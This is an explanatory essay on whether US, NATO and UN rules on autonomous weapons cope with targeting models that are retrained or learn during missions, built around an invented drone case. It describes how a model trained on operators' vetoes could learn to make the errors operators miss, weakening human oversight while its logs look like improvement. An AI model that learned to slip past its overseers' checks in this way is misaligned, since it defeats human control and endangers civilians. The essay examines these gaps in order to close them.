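# Do human-control rules for weapons assume systems that do not learn?

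## What the rules ask of people, and what it means for a weapon to learn

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Rules for these weapons rely heavily on people. Commanders judge when to use force, operators can refuse a target or stop an attack, and testers approve a system before troops get it. All of them expect the weapon to behave as the tested version did. A weapon that keeps learning after approval may start to behave differently, and may even learn from the operators' refusals, which raises the question of whether these safeguards still work.

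Three sets of rules matter most here. The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the current version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, cover all military AI. At the United Nations, states have been discussing lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a Group of Governmental Experts has drafted elements of a possible agreement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update the U.S. directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in September, and the 2023 version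 still appears to be the latest public one.

### A drone that nominates vehicles

Consider an invented case. An army flies a drone system that searches for enemy military vehicles. A machine-learning model on board gives each vehicle in the camera image a score, and when the score is high enough the system sends the operator a nomination, that is, a proposed target. The operator approves the nomination or vetoes it, and the drone strikes only what the operator has approved. (An order to stop an engagement already under way also counts as a veto.)

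Suppose that on an ordinary day the system makes 40 nominations. Five are wrong, such as a farm trailer or a civilian fuel truck. The operator vetoes four of the five, and the fifth is logged as an approval like any other. The catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that operators veto, is 80 per cent. Once a week engineers use the logs to retrain the model, and on Monday the drones fly with the new version.

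This arrangement has a human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a small change to its settings, the drone could instead strike ten seconds after each nomination unless the operator vetoed it. The human would then be on the loop, able to watch and halt the weapon but not needed for it to fire. With another small change, the drone could fly beyond radio range and strike whatever scored high enough, and the human would be out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three phrases to the directive's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system also includes the supervised kind, because such a weapon can keep operating without operator input.

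So the drone in the example is not an autonomous weapon system under the directive as long as an operator approves each target. It also does not fit the description of LAWS in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN group's working draft of December 2025, which covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in at any of those stages. As a semi-autonomous weapon, the drone would still need testing and a legal review in the United States, but not the extra approval by senior officials that most new autonomous weapons need.

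The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected, so the same airframe with the same model could count as semi-autonomous or not, depending on how the army intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed how little people agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

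Autonomy and learning are also separate properties, though they are easily confused. The Israeli-made Harpy, a decades-old drone, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, wait for a radar signal that matches its on-board library, and attack the source without an operator's involvement. It needs no machine learning to do this. By contrast, the drone in the example fires only with permission but changes every week.

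### Human judgement without a human in the loop

At least one of the three sets of rules, the American directive, does not require a human in the loop. Senior officers have got this wrong in public. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then in charge of requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, made a similar remark two months later. CSIS's 2022 article *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called Pelini "simply wrong" and pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either.

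The directive instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. On this reading, a commander who picks the valley, the hours and the type of vehicle could satisfy the requirement with the drone in its out-of-the-loop setting.

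The UN draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but states have not settled how direct the control must be. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the question of whether people may exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility but do not specify when a person must act.

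*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), helps explain why it is open to argument when people must exercise control. It describes three kinds of human control. People can limit the weapon's use by target type, area or duration. They can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where no civilians are present. Or they can supervise the weapon and step in. Only supervision requires somebody to watch while the weapon is operating. The limits on use correspond to what military planners call mission parameters, which may also include the number of engagements.

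Boulanin and colleagues call for human control because an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. To comply, they argue, a user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. Learning directly affects that certainty, whichever kind of control the user relies on.

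### Four cases

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers produce it by running a learning algorithm over a set of training data. To update it, as CSIS describes, they supply a new and usually larger data set that better reflects current conditions. For the drone one can write

score = *f*(*x*, *θ*, *m*)

where *x* is the camera image of a vehicle, *θ* (theta) stands for the parameters, and *m* is whatever the system has stored from earlier events. Show the system the same image twice and the score can differ only if *θ* or *m* has changed. That is enough to tell the cases apart.

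A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. If it also stores nothing, the drone will score a given image in March exactly as it did in the January trials. But accuracy drops as conditions change, such as when snow falls and the enemy drapes nets over its trucks. An operator might notice more odd nominations, but is much less likely to notice military vehicles that the system has stopped nominating, because nothing appears on the screen. This drawback of freezing a model gives armies a reason to retrain it.

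With retraining between missions, as in the example, *θ* changes once a week on the ground. The engineers know about the change and can run the old and new versions over the same images before release. The operator sees the same screen as before and may not know that anything is different. Suppose the past fortnight's logs contain many vetoed fuel trucks. The new version gives fuel trucks lower scores, as intended, but because all vehicle types share the same parameters, the adjustment may also push military tankers below the threshold or lift farm trailers above it. Nobody will find that out before Monday unless they check for it. After a year, the drone is running its fifty-third version, and the original trials covered only the first.

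If a drone learned during a mission, each approval or veto would adjust *θ* slightly on board, and the next nomination would come from a model that no engineer had examined. Two drones that took off with identical models could have different ones within hours. After landing, technicians could compare the parameters with the approved set and see that they had changed, but the comparison would not show how the changes affected the nominations. If a drone crashed, its last version might be lost, and an investigator could not then rerun the decision that led to a bad strike. The UN draft calls this kind of learning "real-time machine learning".

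The remaining case is adaptation without retraining, in which a frozen model behaves differently because of what is in its memory or its recent inputs. *θ* stays fixed and *m* grows. Chatbots do this routinely, answering the same question differently depending on what came earlier in the conversation. The drone system might keep the operator's last fifty decisions and raise the score of any vehicle that resembles the ones approved.

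Learning through stored memory would be the hardest change to notice for a technician who checked only the model file, because the file would still match the approved one exactly. An engineer could truthfully call the model frozen. Testers who began every trial with an empty memory would never see the effect. Clearing the memory before each flight would stop the carry-over between missions, but not within a mission. An army could also combine this kind of learning with weekly retraining.

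### How a rule can assume a fixed system

Armed forces check weapons in several established ways. Test and evaluation covers the trials and analysis that show a system performs safely and as intended. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether the change broke anything. For example, the engineers might run each Monday's version on the 2,000 images that the original had to pass. A weapons review is a state's check of whether it can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. None of these checks requires a system that stays the same, but a rule built on them can still assume one in its text, evidence or remedy.

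The text of a rule may make no provision for change. This is not always a defect, because a duty to have an operator approve every target applies to every version of a system. It becomes a problem when a duty applies at a single moment, such as approval before fielding, and no later event triggers it again. The American directive and the UN draft both contain provisions on modified systems, but it is harder to tell how many changes those provisions cover. An annual review of the directive, for instance, keeps the rule current but does not by itself require anyone to examine a weapon that changes every week.

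A rule may explicitly provide for change and still rest on evidence that holds only for the version examined. Suppose the drone's original model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the civilian vehicles in its trials, and that figure supported both the approval and the legal review. For a retrained version, the figure is a guess until somebody measures again. Operator training becomes outdated in the same way. If operators were taught that the system mistakes farm trailers for towed guns, but the new version mistakes fuel trucks for them instead, they will watch for the wrong error. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the UN draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability as "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". If that is right, out-of-date evidence weakens the operator's control as well as the approval and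 legal review.

The remedy is to veto the nomination or shut the system down when the weapon gets something wrong. Either one stops the immediate strike. A veto has no effect on later nominations if the system does not learn from it, but in the example every veto becomes training data. The model may learn to make fewer wrong nominations, or it may learn to make the wrong nominations that operators tend to miss. Suppose that after two months five nominations in 40 are still wrong, but the operator now vetoes two of them instead of four. The catch rate has halved to 40 per cent, but the log shows fewer vetoes, as it would if the model had improved.

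An army could drop one of these assumptions and keep another. For example, it could require full regression tests, a fresh legal review and new operator training after every retraining, and still depend on a veto whose effect on the next version nobody had measured.

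## The view that US and NATO rules already provide for learning weapons

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that those rules already deal with change. The U.S. directive requires new tests when a weapon changes, and retraining its model is a change. NATO's principles call for testing throughout a system's life. On this view, the army in the drone example only needs to apply the existing rules each time it retrains the model.

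The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, reads the directive in much this way. In its March 2026 primer, it says that any change to a system's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would require the weapon to be tested again to confirm that it still has its safety features and operates as intended. But machine learning is the Service's own example. The directive's provisions do not mention it, so the case for this view depends on how much their general clauses about change cover.

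### Duties that apply to every version

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies most of its duties to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so they cover the drone even while an operator approves every target. The first is the human judgement requirement, which governs design and therefore applies to the drone's fifty-third version as much as to the original. Under this requirement, according to a Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, someone has to judge the conditions where the weapon will be used and choose to send it, after which it may act by itself.

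The quality of that decision depends on how well the person knows the weapon, and the directive supports it with training and realistic trials. The trials must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods in response. They must also show that it completes engagements within the time and area that commanders intended or, if it cannot, breaks off or requests more input from the operator. The directive has no phrase like "adaptive adversaries" for weapons that learn.

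Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not define the term, but engineers generally use it for behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when parts of a system interact with each other or their surroundings. A defender of the rules could rely heavily on this clause, because testers of the drone could simulate twelve weeks of approvals and vetoes, retrain the model after each one, and look at what the last version nominates. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), tied the analysis to the effects of complex operational environments. The 2023 text dropped those words, so the analysis now seems to also cover behaviour that stems from the operators' own decisions.

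The directive's clauses on interfaces and deactivation require that trained operators find the interface easy to understand, get "transparent feedback on system status", and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not list what counts as status. A careful programme office could include the version number and the latest known errors. The operator on Monday morning would then at least know that the model had changed and now tended to confuse fuel trucks with military tankers.

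Several duties continue after a weapon is fielded. The services must periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do. Legal reviews must cover the intended "modification" of a weapon as well as its purchase; the corresponding 2012 clause did not mention modification. Commanders must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification and operator training. This last duty may be the most demanding for a retrained weapon. If testers have examined only the January version, a commander who uses a version retrained in June is arguably using the weapon in a way that its testing does not support.

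### Is a retrained model a new operating state?

The Congressional Research Service's remark is based on a provision in the directive's section on testing. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification, validation, and test and evaluation (T&E) to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A sub-clause, which begins "As directed by the DOT&E", adds that testers must put every "new or revised operating state" through further tests suited to it, so that they can "characterize the system behavior". The DOT&E is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief official for testing weapons under realistic conditions.

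The glossary defines an operating state as "A variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and so are the drone's parameters *θ*. Read literally, the definition makes every Monday's version a new operating state. The Congressional Research Service reaches the same result. But the drone's stored memory *m* is also a list of numbers. If the drone records the operator's decisions, each of the 40 decisions in a day would create another state, and no test team could keep up.

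Engineers often use "state" more narrowly, to mean a mode such as idle, searching, tracking or engaging. The directive's related term "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one state to another, fits this narrower meaning better. An engineer could easily draw that table for four modes, but not for every possible setting of a large model's parameters. If the drafters meant modes, the sub-clause does not apply to retraining that changes which trucks score highly, because the modes stay the same.

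Defenders of the rules can argue that the broader sentence covers retraining, because a retrained model is different software and so is surely one of "any further changes to the system". But that sentence requires less. Testers might show that critical safety features still work by checking that the drone stays inside its assigned area and stops when told to, whereas characterising its behaviour would require them to measure which vehicles it now misidentifies. The Service's reading therefore makes a practical difference, and the text allows either reading.

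### What changed between 2012 and 2023

In the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the policy stayed the same. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also saw added clarity rather than substantial change. The trade publication Breaking Defense noted that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. This seems a fair description of the whole document, but the wording on weapons that change after testing changed quite a lot, and not all in one direction.

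| Subject | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after initial operational testing | "any further changes" must go through testing | The same, but "as directed by the DOT&E" and with "appropriate" testing |
| Software | "A regression test of the software shall be applied" | Testing by "best-available DoD means and methods" |
| New or revised operating state | "integrated T&E" | "appropriate and tailored additional T&E", as directed by the DOT&E |
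| Monitoring for changes that call for more testing | No specific clause | The service that owns the weapon must provide for it |
| Substantially changed algorithms | No specific clause | New senior review for autonomous weapons |
| Waiver of senior review | Does not extend to the legal review | States no exception for the legal review |

The 2012 directive required regression tests, but the current one drops the term and its definition and leaves the choice of test open. This may matter little in practice, since repeating old tests after a change is ordinary software engineering and would presumably count among the best available methods.

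The director's role also grew. In 2012 the phrase "as directed by" the DOT&E applied only to a full retest of the system, but it now also applies to the general sentence on changes. This could mean that the director decides how testers examine a change, or whether they examine it at all. Another clause favours the first reading, because it separately requires the services to test "any changes to the system" after initial operational testing.

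The defenders' best evidence is a requirement that was not in the directive's 2012 version. Testers must now confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, they must also have demonstrated that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive therefore treats the ability to make updates quickly as a safety feature. But the clause describes a repair, in which somebody notices a fault, engineers fix it, and testers check the result. The drone can change on the basis of last week's approvals without anyone noticing anything.

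### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Some of the checks these officials must make bear directly on learning. Before fielding, for example, they verify that monitoring is in place to catch changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. Operators' logged decisions are data inputs to the next round of training, so this monitoring could reasonably include the feedback loop in which operators' vetoes shape new versions.

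A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough to fall outside the approval. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not the previous version, so many small changes could together require a new review. As written, the rule is a good answer to the worry about drift.

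This is less certain because the directive gives no measure of "substantially". A programme manager could also argue that a retrained model still runs the same algorithm with different numbers in it, so all fifty-three versions share one approval. Reviewers could prevent this by writing limits into the approval, which the directive allows but does not require. For instance, the approval could lapse if the model wrongly flags more than 4 per cent of civilian vehicles.

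The drone in the example never reaches these reviewers. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review as long as they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. So are certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. All of these still need testing under the general rules, but the clauses on monitoring data inputs and on substantially changed algorithms apply only to weapons that need senior review.

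Defenders can answer that a semi-autonomous weapon needs less review by senior officials because a person chooses every target. That is reasonable if operators catch most of the wrong targets the weapon nominates. In the example, the share they catch halves in two months, but the exemption does not depend on that share.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text excluded the legal review from this waiver, and the 2023 text does not repeat that exception. The omission probably matters less than it appears to, because the waiver covers only the senior review provisions. A separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, and the testing section is also separate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any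 waiver, and the 2025 act requires an annual report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch's February 2023 review of the new directive called it an inadequate response to the dangers of these weapons and favoured a treaty instead. It objected that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, leaving out other agencies such as the CIA. This objection also applies to learning, since another agency could retrain an armed drone every week without being subject to the directive. Another weakness is that outsiders cannot see how reviewers handle modified weapons. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the process, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any particular system. It is therefore hard to establish whether any reviewer has ever treated a retrained model as a substantial change.

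### NATO's six principles

NATO's six principles come from the AI strategy that allied defence ministers endorsed in October 2021. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability calls for well-defined uses, with testing and assurance within those uses throughout the system's life cycle. Governability calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

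The wording of NATO's principles closely follows the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which the Department of Defense's 2023 directive incorporates. NATO therefore adds little to the rules for American weapons. For allies with less detailed rules of their own, NATO's principles may be the main standard they share with other members.

A duty to test across the life cycle suits a learning weapon better than a duty to test after a change, because it always applies and no event has to trigger it. It covers the drone's new version every Monday, whether or not anyone regards that version as a modification. But the principle sets no interval between tests and no pass mark, and it leaves the choice of tester to NATO and national procedures.

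The NATO principles are a political commitment with no legal force of their own, and each government applies them through its own procurement rules and weapons reviews. An ally that fielded a badly tested learning weapon might break IHL or its own national law, but ignoring the reliability principle would not breach a NATO treaty obligation. Defenders can point out that common standards often start as political commitments, and that allies have a practical reason to meet them because their forces have to operate together.

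To put the principles into practice, NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in October 2022. Its first task was to develop, by the end of 2023, a certification standard for responsible AI that companies and armed forces could use to check their projects against the principles. Certification could close much of the gap if retrained systems had to be certified again, but NATO's public summaries of its strategy do not specify when that would be required. The revised strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and listed an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI among its desired outcomes, so almost three years after committing to life-cycle testing, the allies were still building a shared system for it.

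### Gradual change, stored memory and the veto

A rule's wording, the evidence it requires and the remedy it provides can each assume a fixed system. The wording of the US and NATO rules largely avoids this, since neither assumes that a weapon stays as it was at approval. Their evidence and remedies are harder to apply to learning weapons, because the US clauses work best when a weapon changes in distinct steps and is tested after each one.

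Even a drone retrained weekly can pass such tests while getting steadily worse, if each change is small. Suppose the engineers release each new version as long as its rate of wrongly flagging civilian vehicles is no more than 0.2 percentage points above the previous version's. Starting from the original 3 per cent, the rate could reach 5 per cent in ten weeks with every version passing. If they instead compared each version with the approved one and allowed a total rise of 0.5 points, the third new version would fail, at 3.6 per cent. The directive makes the approved weapon the baseline for senior review but specifies no baseline for ordinary testing after a change.

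The directive also requires the service that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring, in coordination with the DOT&E and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Defenders can argue that the service is the right choice because it has the logs and the engineers, and that the two central offices provide an outside check. But that check may not be strong. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

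If the drone learned during a mission, no one could test a change before the drone used it. The defenders can reply that a weapon that cannot meet the testing clause should not be in the field, so the directive already rules out unrestricted learning in flight. This reply works only if officials count each parameter adjustment as a change to the system. A programme office might instead say that the approved system includes the learning algorithm, so a drone that learns as designed has not changed.

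The same argument is even easier to make about adaptation without retraining, where only the memory has grown. Defenders can rely on two clauses, reading a fuller memory as a new value of a "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" and the analysis of emergent behaviour as something that should include trials in which the memory is not empty. Both readings are sensible, but nobody could retest the drone after every stored decision. In practice, the first reading would have to mean testing a range of memories in advance and then limiting what the system may store. The directive does not spell out either step.

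The directive's clauses relevant to the veto require a usable interface, trained operators and a way to switch functions off. For weapons under senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. None of these clauses requires anyone to measure the catch rate or find out what the system does with the vetoes. The drone could satisfy all of them in both January and March, even if the catch rate had halved in between.

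A defender could reply that operator control is one of the "critical safety features" that testers must show have not degraded. The directive does not define that phrase, which allows this argument. Its definition of failure also supports the argument, since it lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes, and the services must design their systems to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A conscientious tester might well read the text this way and run a trial with operators and planted errors after each update. But another tester could comply by checking only that the veto button stops the strike and recording a pass.

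NATO's governability principle has the same problem. The ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour is useful when a drone starts nominating ambulances as targets, but less so when the share of wrong nominations stays the same and operators catch fewer of them. In that case, no single nomination looks like a reason to shut the system down.

### A directive under revision

The Pentagon is under orders to replace the directive that its defenders rely on. The White House memorandum that ordered the update gives some idea of what the new text should contain. It calls for controllable AI systems and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. That requirement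 would stop a contractor from quietly retraining the drone's model, but it would not affect an army that retrains the model itself.

Other policy has moved towards fewer restraints without amending the directive. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to the Arms Control Association, this implied that the department would reassess earlier limits. Officials also describe the directive as stricter than its text. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

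The public debate about the update has been mostly about definitions. In July 2026 Tan argued in the online journal *Just Security* that the directive needs tighter definitions, not a complete rewrite. Tan finds it unclear how broad a target group may be, though the glossary excludes a general class or type of target. Tan also gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the formation scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether they may hunt for the tanks one by one. Learning adds to this problem because an operator who selects a formation relies on the model to identify which vehicles belong to it, and retraining can change which vehicles it includes. Tan's proposals do not address systems that change after approval.

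CSIS proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would matter for learning because the current directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If the army moved the drone's scoring model to a headquarters server that sent target nominations to several kinds of weapon, army lawyers could argue that the directive no longer covered the model or its retraining.

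In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require ways for operators to intervene, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Congress had not passed the final bill by early December.

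For the drone, the records could be the most useful of these provisions. A vetoed fuel truck might enter the repository as a near miss, but one that the operator wrongly approved would look like a success until somebody checked. With the selection data on file, investigators could review a sample of approvals, count the mistakes, and work out whether the catch rate had fallen.

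## The view that a weapon must not change its own mission

A drone that learns during a mission can't be tested after every change, because it acts on each new version of its model before anyone can examine it. Several governments and humanitarian organisations want states to forbid such weapons or limit them tightly, but they disagree about how much to forbid. China and France object to weapons that rewrite their own task, while the ICRC would rule out any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot predict. Negotiators at the UN talks responded to this concern with a clause on mission parameters, which they were still changing in the last week of negotiations in September 2026.

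### Why unforeseeable effects make an attack unlawful

IHL imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS put it in the December 2025 draft. So a person has to judge before an attack whether it would be lawful, and that judgement depends on a forecast of what the weapon will do. If the weapon can rewrite its own rules for choosing targets after launch, the forecast may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. In that case nobody has properly judged the attack lawful, even if no civilians happen to die.

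Suppose a commander sends the drone, in its out-of-the-loop setting, over a valley with about 100 civilian vehicles. The model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of civilian vehicles in its trials, so the commander can expect about three false targets and might shrink the area or choose another hour to reduce the number. If the model learns in flight and its error rate could be anywhere between 1 and 20 per cent, the commander can expect anything from one false target to 20, a range too wide to be much use for weighing civilian harm against military gain.

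A guaranteed limit on the error rate would restore most of the commander's ability to plan. If engineers could show that the rate would never exceed 4 per cent, the commander could plan for about four false targets. The December draft does not rule out learning within such a limit, because it prohibits the use of LAWS only if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The argument therefore supports a ban only on learning that nobody can keep within known bounds. Such bounds are hard to guarantee, because the drone learns from what it sees on the battlefield, and the enemy can influence what it sees.

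Critics of a ban can answer that frozen models fail too, for instance when snow falls, and that learning might reduce the number of false targets. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued more broadly that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war and saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But a commander can rely on an improvement from learning only if somebody has measured it. Engineers can retrain the drone overnight and measure the result before the next flight, so a ban on learning in flight mainly delays improvements by hours. That delay could matter a great deal if the enemy changes its camouflage in the middle of a battle.

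### How much each would forbid

China brought learning into the debate early. Its 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: lethality, full autonomy throughout the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution". China used "evolution" to mean that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions in a way "exceeding human expectations". In a second paper, in 2022, China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wanted states to ban. It considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

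On the natural reading of both papers, a weapon must have all five features to belong to the unacceptable class. The drone in the example, set to learn in flight and strike without approval, would have at most three. It stays outside the class however much it learns, as long as an operator can still order it to stop. Few armies would want a weapon they cannot stop, and IHL already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. China's ban would therefore rule out very few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

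France pays more attention to who approves a change. It separates fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it has said it will not develop or use, from partially autonomous ones, which it would regulate. A 2021 opinion by the French defence ministry's ethics committee classed weapons as fully autonomous if they can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, especially the rules for engaging targets, and can act without any assessment by commanders. In the UN talks, France has similarly described fully autonomous systems as those that set their own objectives, or that alter their initial programme or mission framework without human validation.

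This approach would allow weekly retraining, because engineers release each version, but not a drone that redrew its own search area without alerting anyone. The implications of France's position are less clear for a drone that stays in its area but learns in flight which vehicles to strike. Its parameters have changed without human validation, but a lawyer could argue that its programme has not changed, because the programme always included learning.

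In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would cover a drone whose behaviour changed unpredictably in flight, but also a model that no longer learned if nobody could explain or predict what it would strike. It might allow a learning weapon if its makers could show how much its behaviour could change. Human Rights Watch reaches a similar result through meaningful human control. Its 2020 treaty proposals counted predictability and reliability among the components of such control, so a weapon that became unpredictable through learning would fail this test even if a person had launched it and could recall it.

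An effects-based rule has a practical advantage for systems with stored memory, because it applies even if the model has not changed. But someone has to decide how much predictability is enough, and states have been reluctant to set a figure.

### Which weapons the UN text covers

On 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, China asked to narrow the description of LAWS, the subject of the talks, to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate argued that the description might otherwise include a device for marking or illuminating targets that hit somebody by accident. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre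 anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks. Learning makes China's proposal harder to defend, because a model's behaviour after a year of retraining may be hard to predict from the purpose it was designed for.

The group did not adopt China's wording. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the final description depends on whether a system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. The drone from the example could already be a LAWS under this UN description, since a small change to its settings would let it strike alone. The American directive classes the same drone as semi-autonomous as long as the army intends an operator to approve every target.

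Sari also thinks the new phrase "operating together" could extend the description to sensors and analysis software elsewhere in a network. The description might then cover a scoring model on a headquarters server, which army lawyers could try to keep outside the American directive.

A system does not count as a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair recorded the understanding that this means something like a particular formation, and that a category such as "tanks" is too broad. A drone sent after one enemy column could therefore fall outside the UN rules on learning, even though its model decides which vehicles belong to the column. Ireland's delegate had warned earlier that week that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer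 a system operates. If the model is also learning during that time, the assessment could go out of date even faster.

### The mission-parameters clause in successive drafts

The December draft asked states to ensure that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". It gave "real-time machine learning" as one way a system might modify them. The clause was one of the measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control, so it was weaker than the draft's prohibition on using weapons with unforeseeable effects.

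Because the text names machine learning, it would be difficult to defend the programme office's argument that a drone which learns as designed has not been modified.

In January 2026 the chair discussed the draft with observers, including states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some of them were uneasy about the wording on machine learning, including the word "significantly". One problem is that the word seems to allow a weapon to make smaller changes to its own mission.

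Small changes to a mission can add up. Suppose a drone has a search area of 100 square kilometres and extends it by 3 per cent every hour as it learns where vehicles tend to hide. After 12 hours the area is about 143 square kilometres. No single extension looks significant, but the total would matter to a commander who had chosen the boundary to keep the drone away from a town. The December draft does not specify whether to compare each change with the previous setting or with the original order.

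At the March session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. The dispute put the whole list of measures at some risk, including the mission-parameters clause, which was one of the ways states were supposed to exercise control. If states owed only good faith and care, there would have been less reason to ask them for a technical barrier against self-modification.

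The chair issued a new text on 5 June and, according to a United Nations transcript, carried it into the draft final report of 7 July. The July draft therefore kept the wording but changed the format to a report with numbered paragraphs. In August the ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control in that draft. By then the chair had circulated further suggestions for discussion, with different numbering again. The dates below follow the list of documents kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

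| Date | Document | Mission parameters | Legal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Box III, 7C | Box IV, 1 and 2 |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | Within paragraph 36 | Paragraph 38 |
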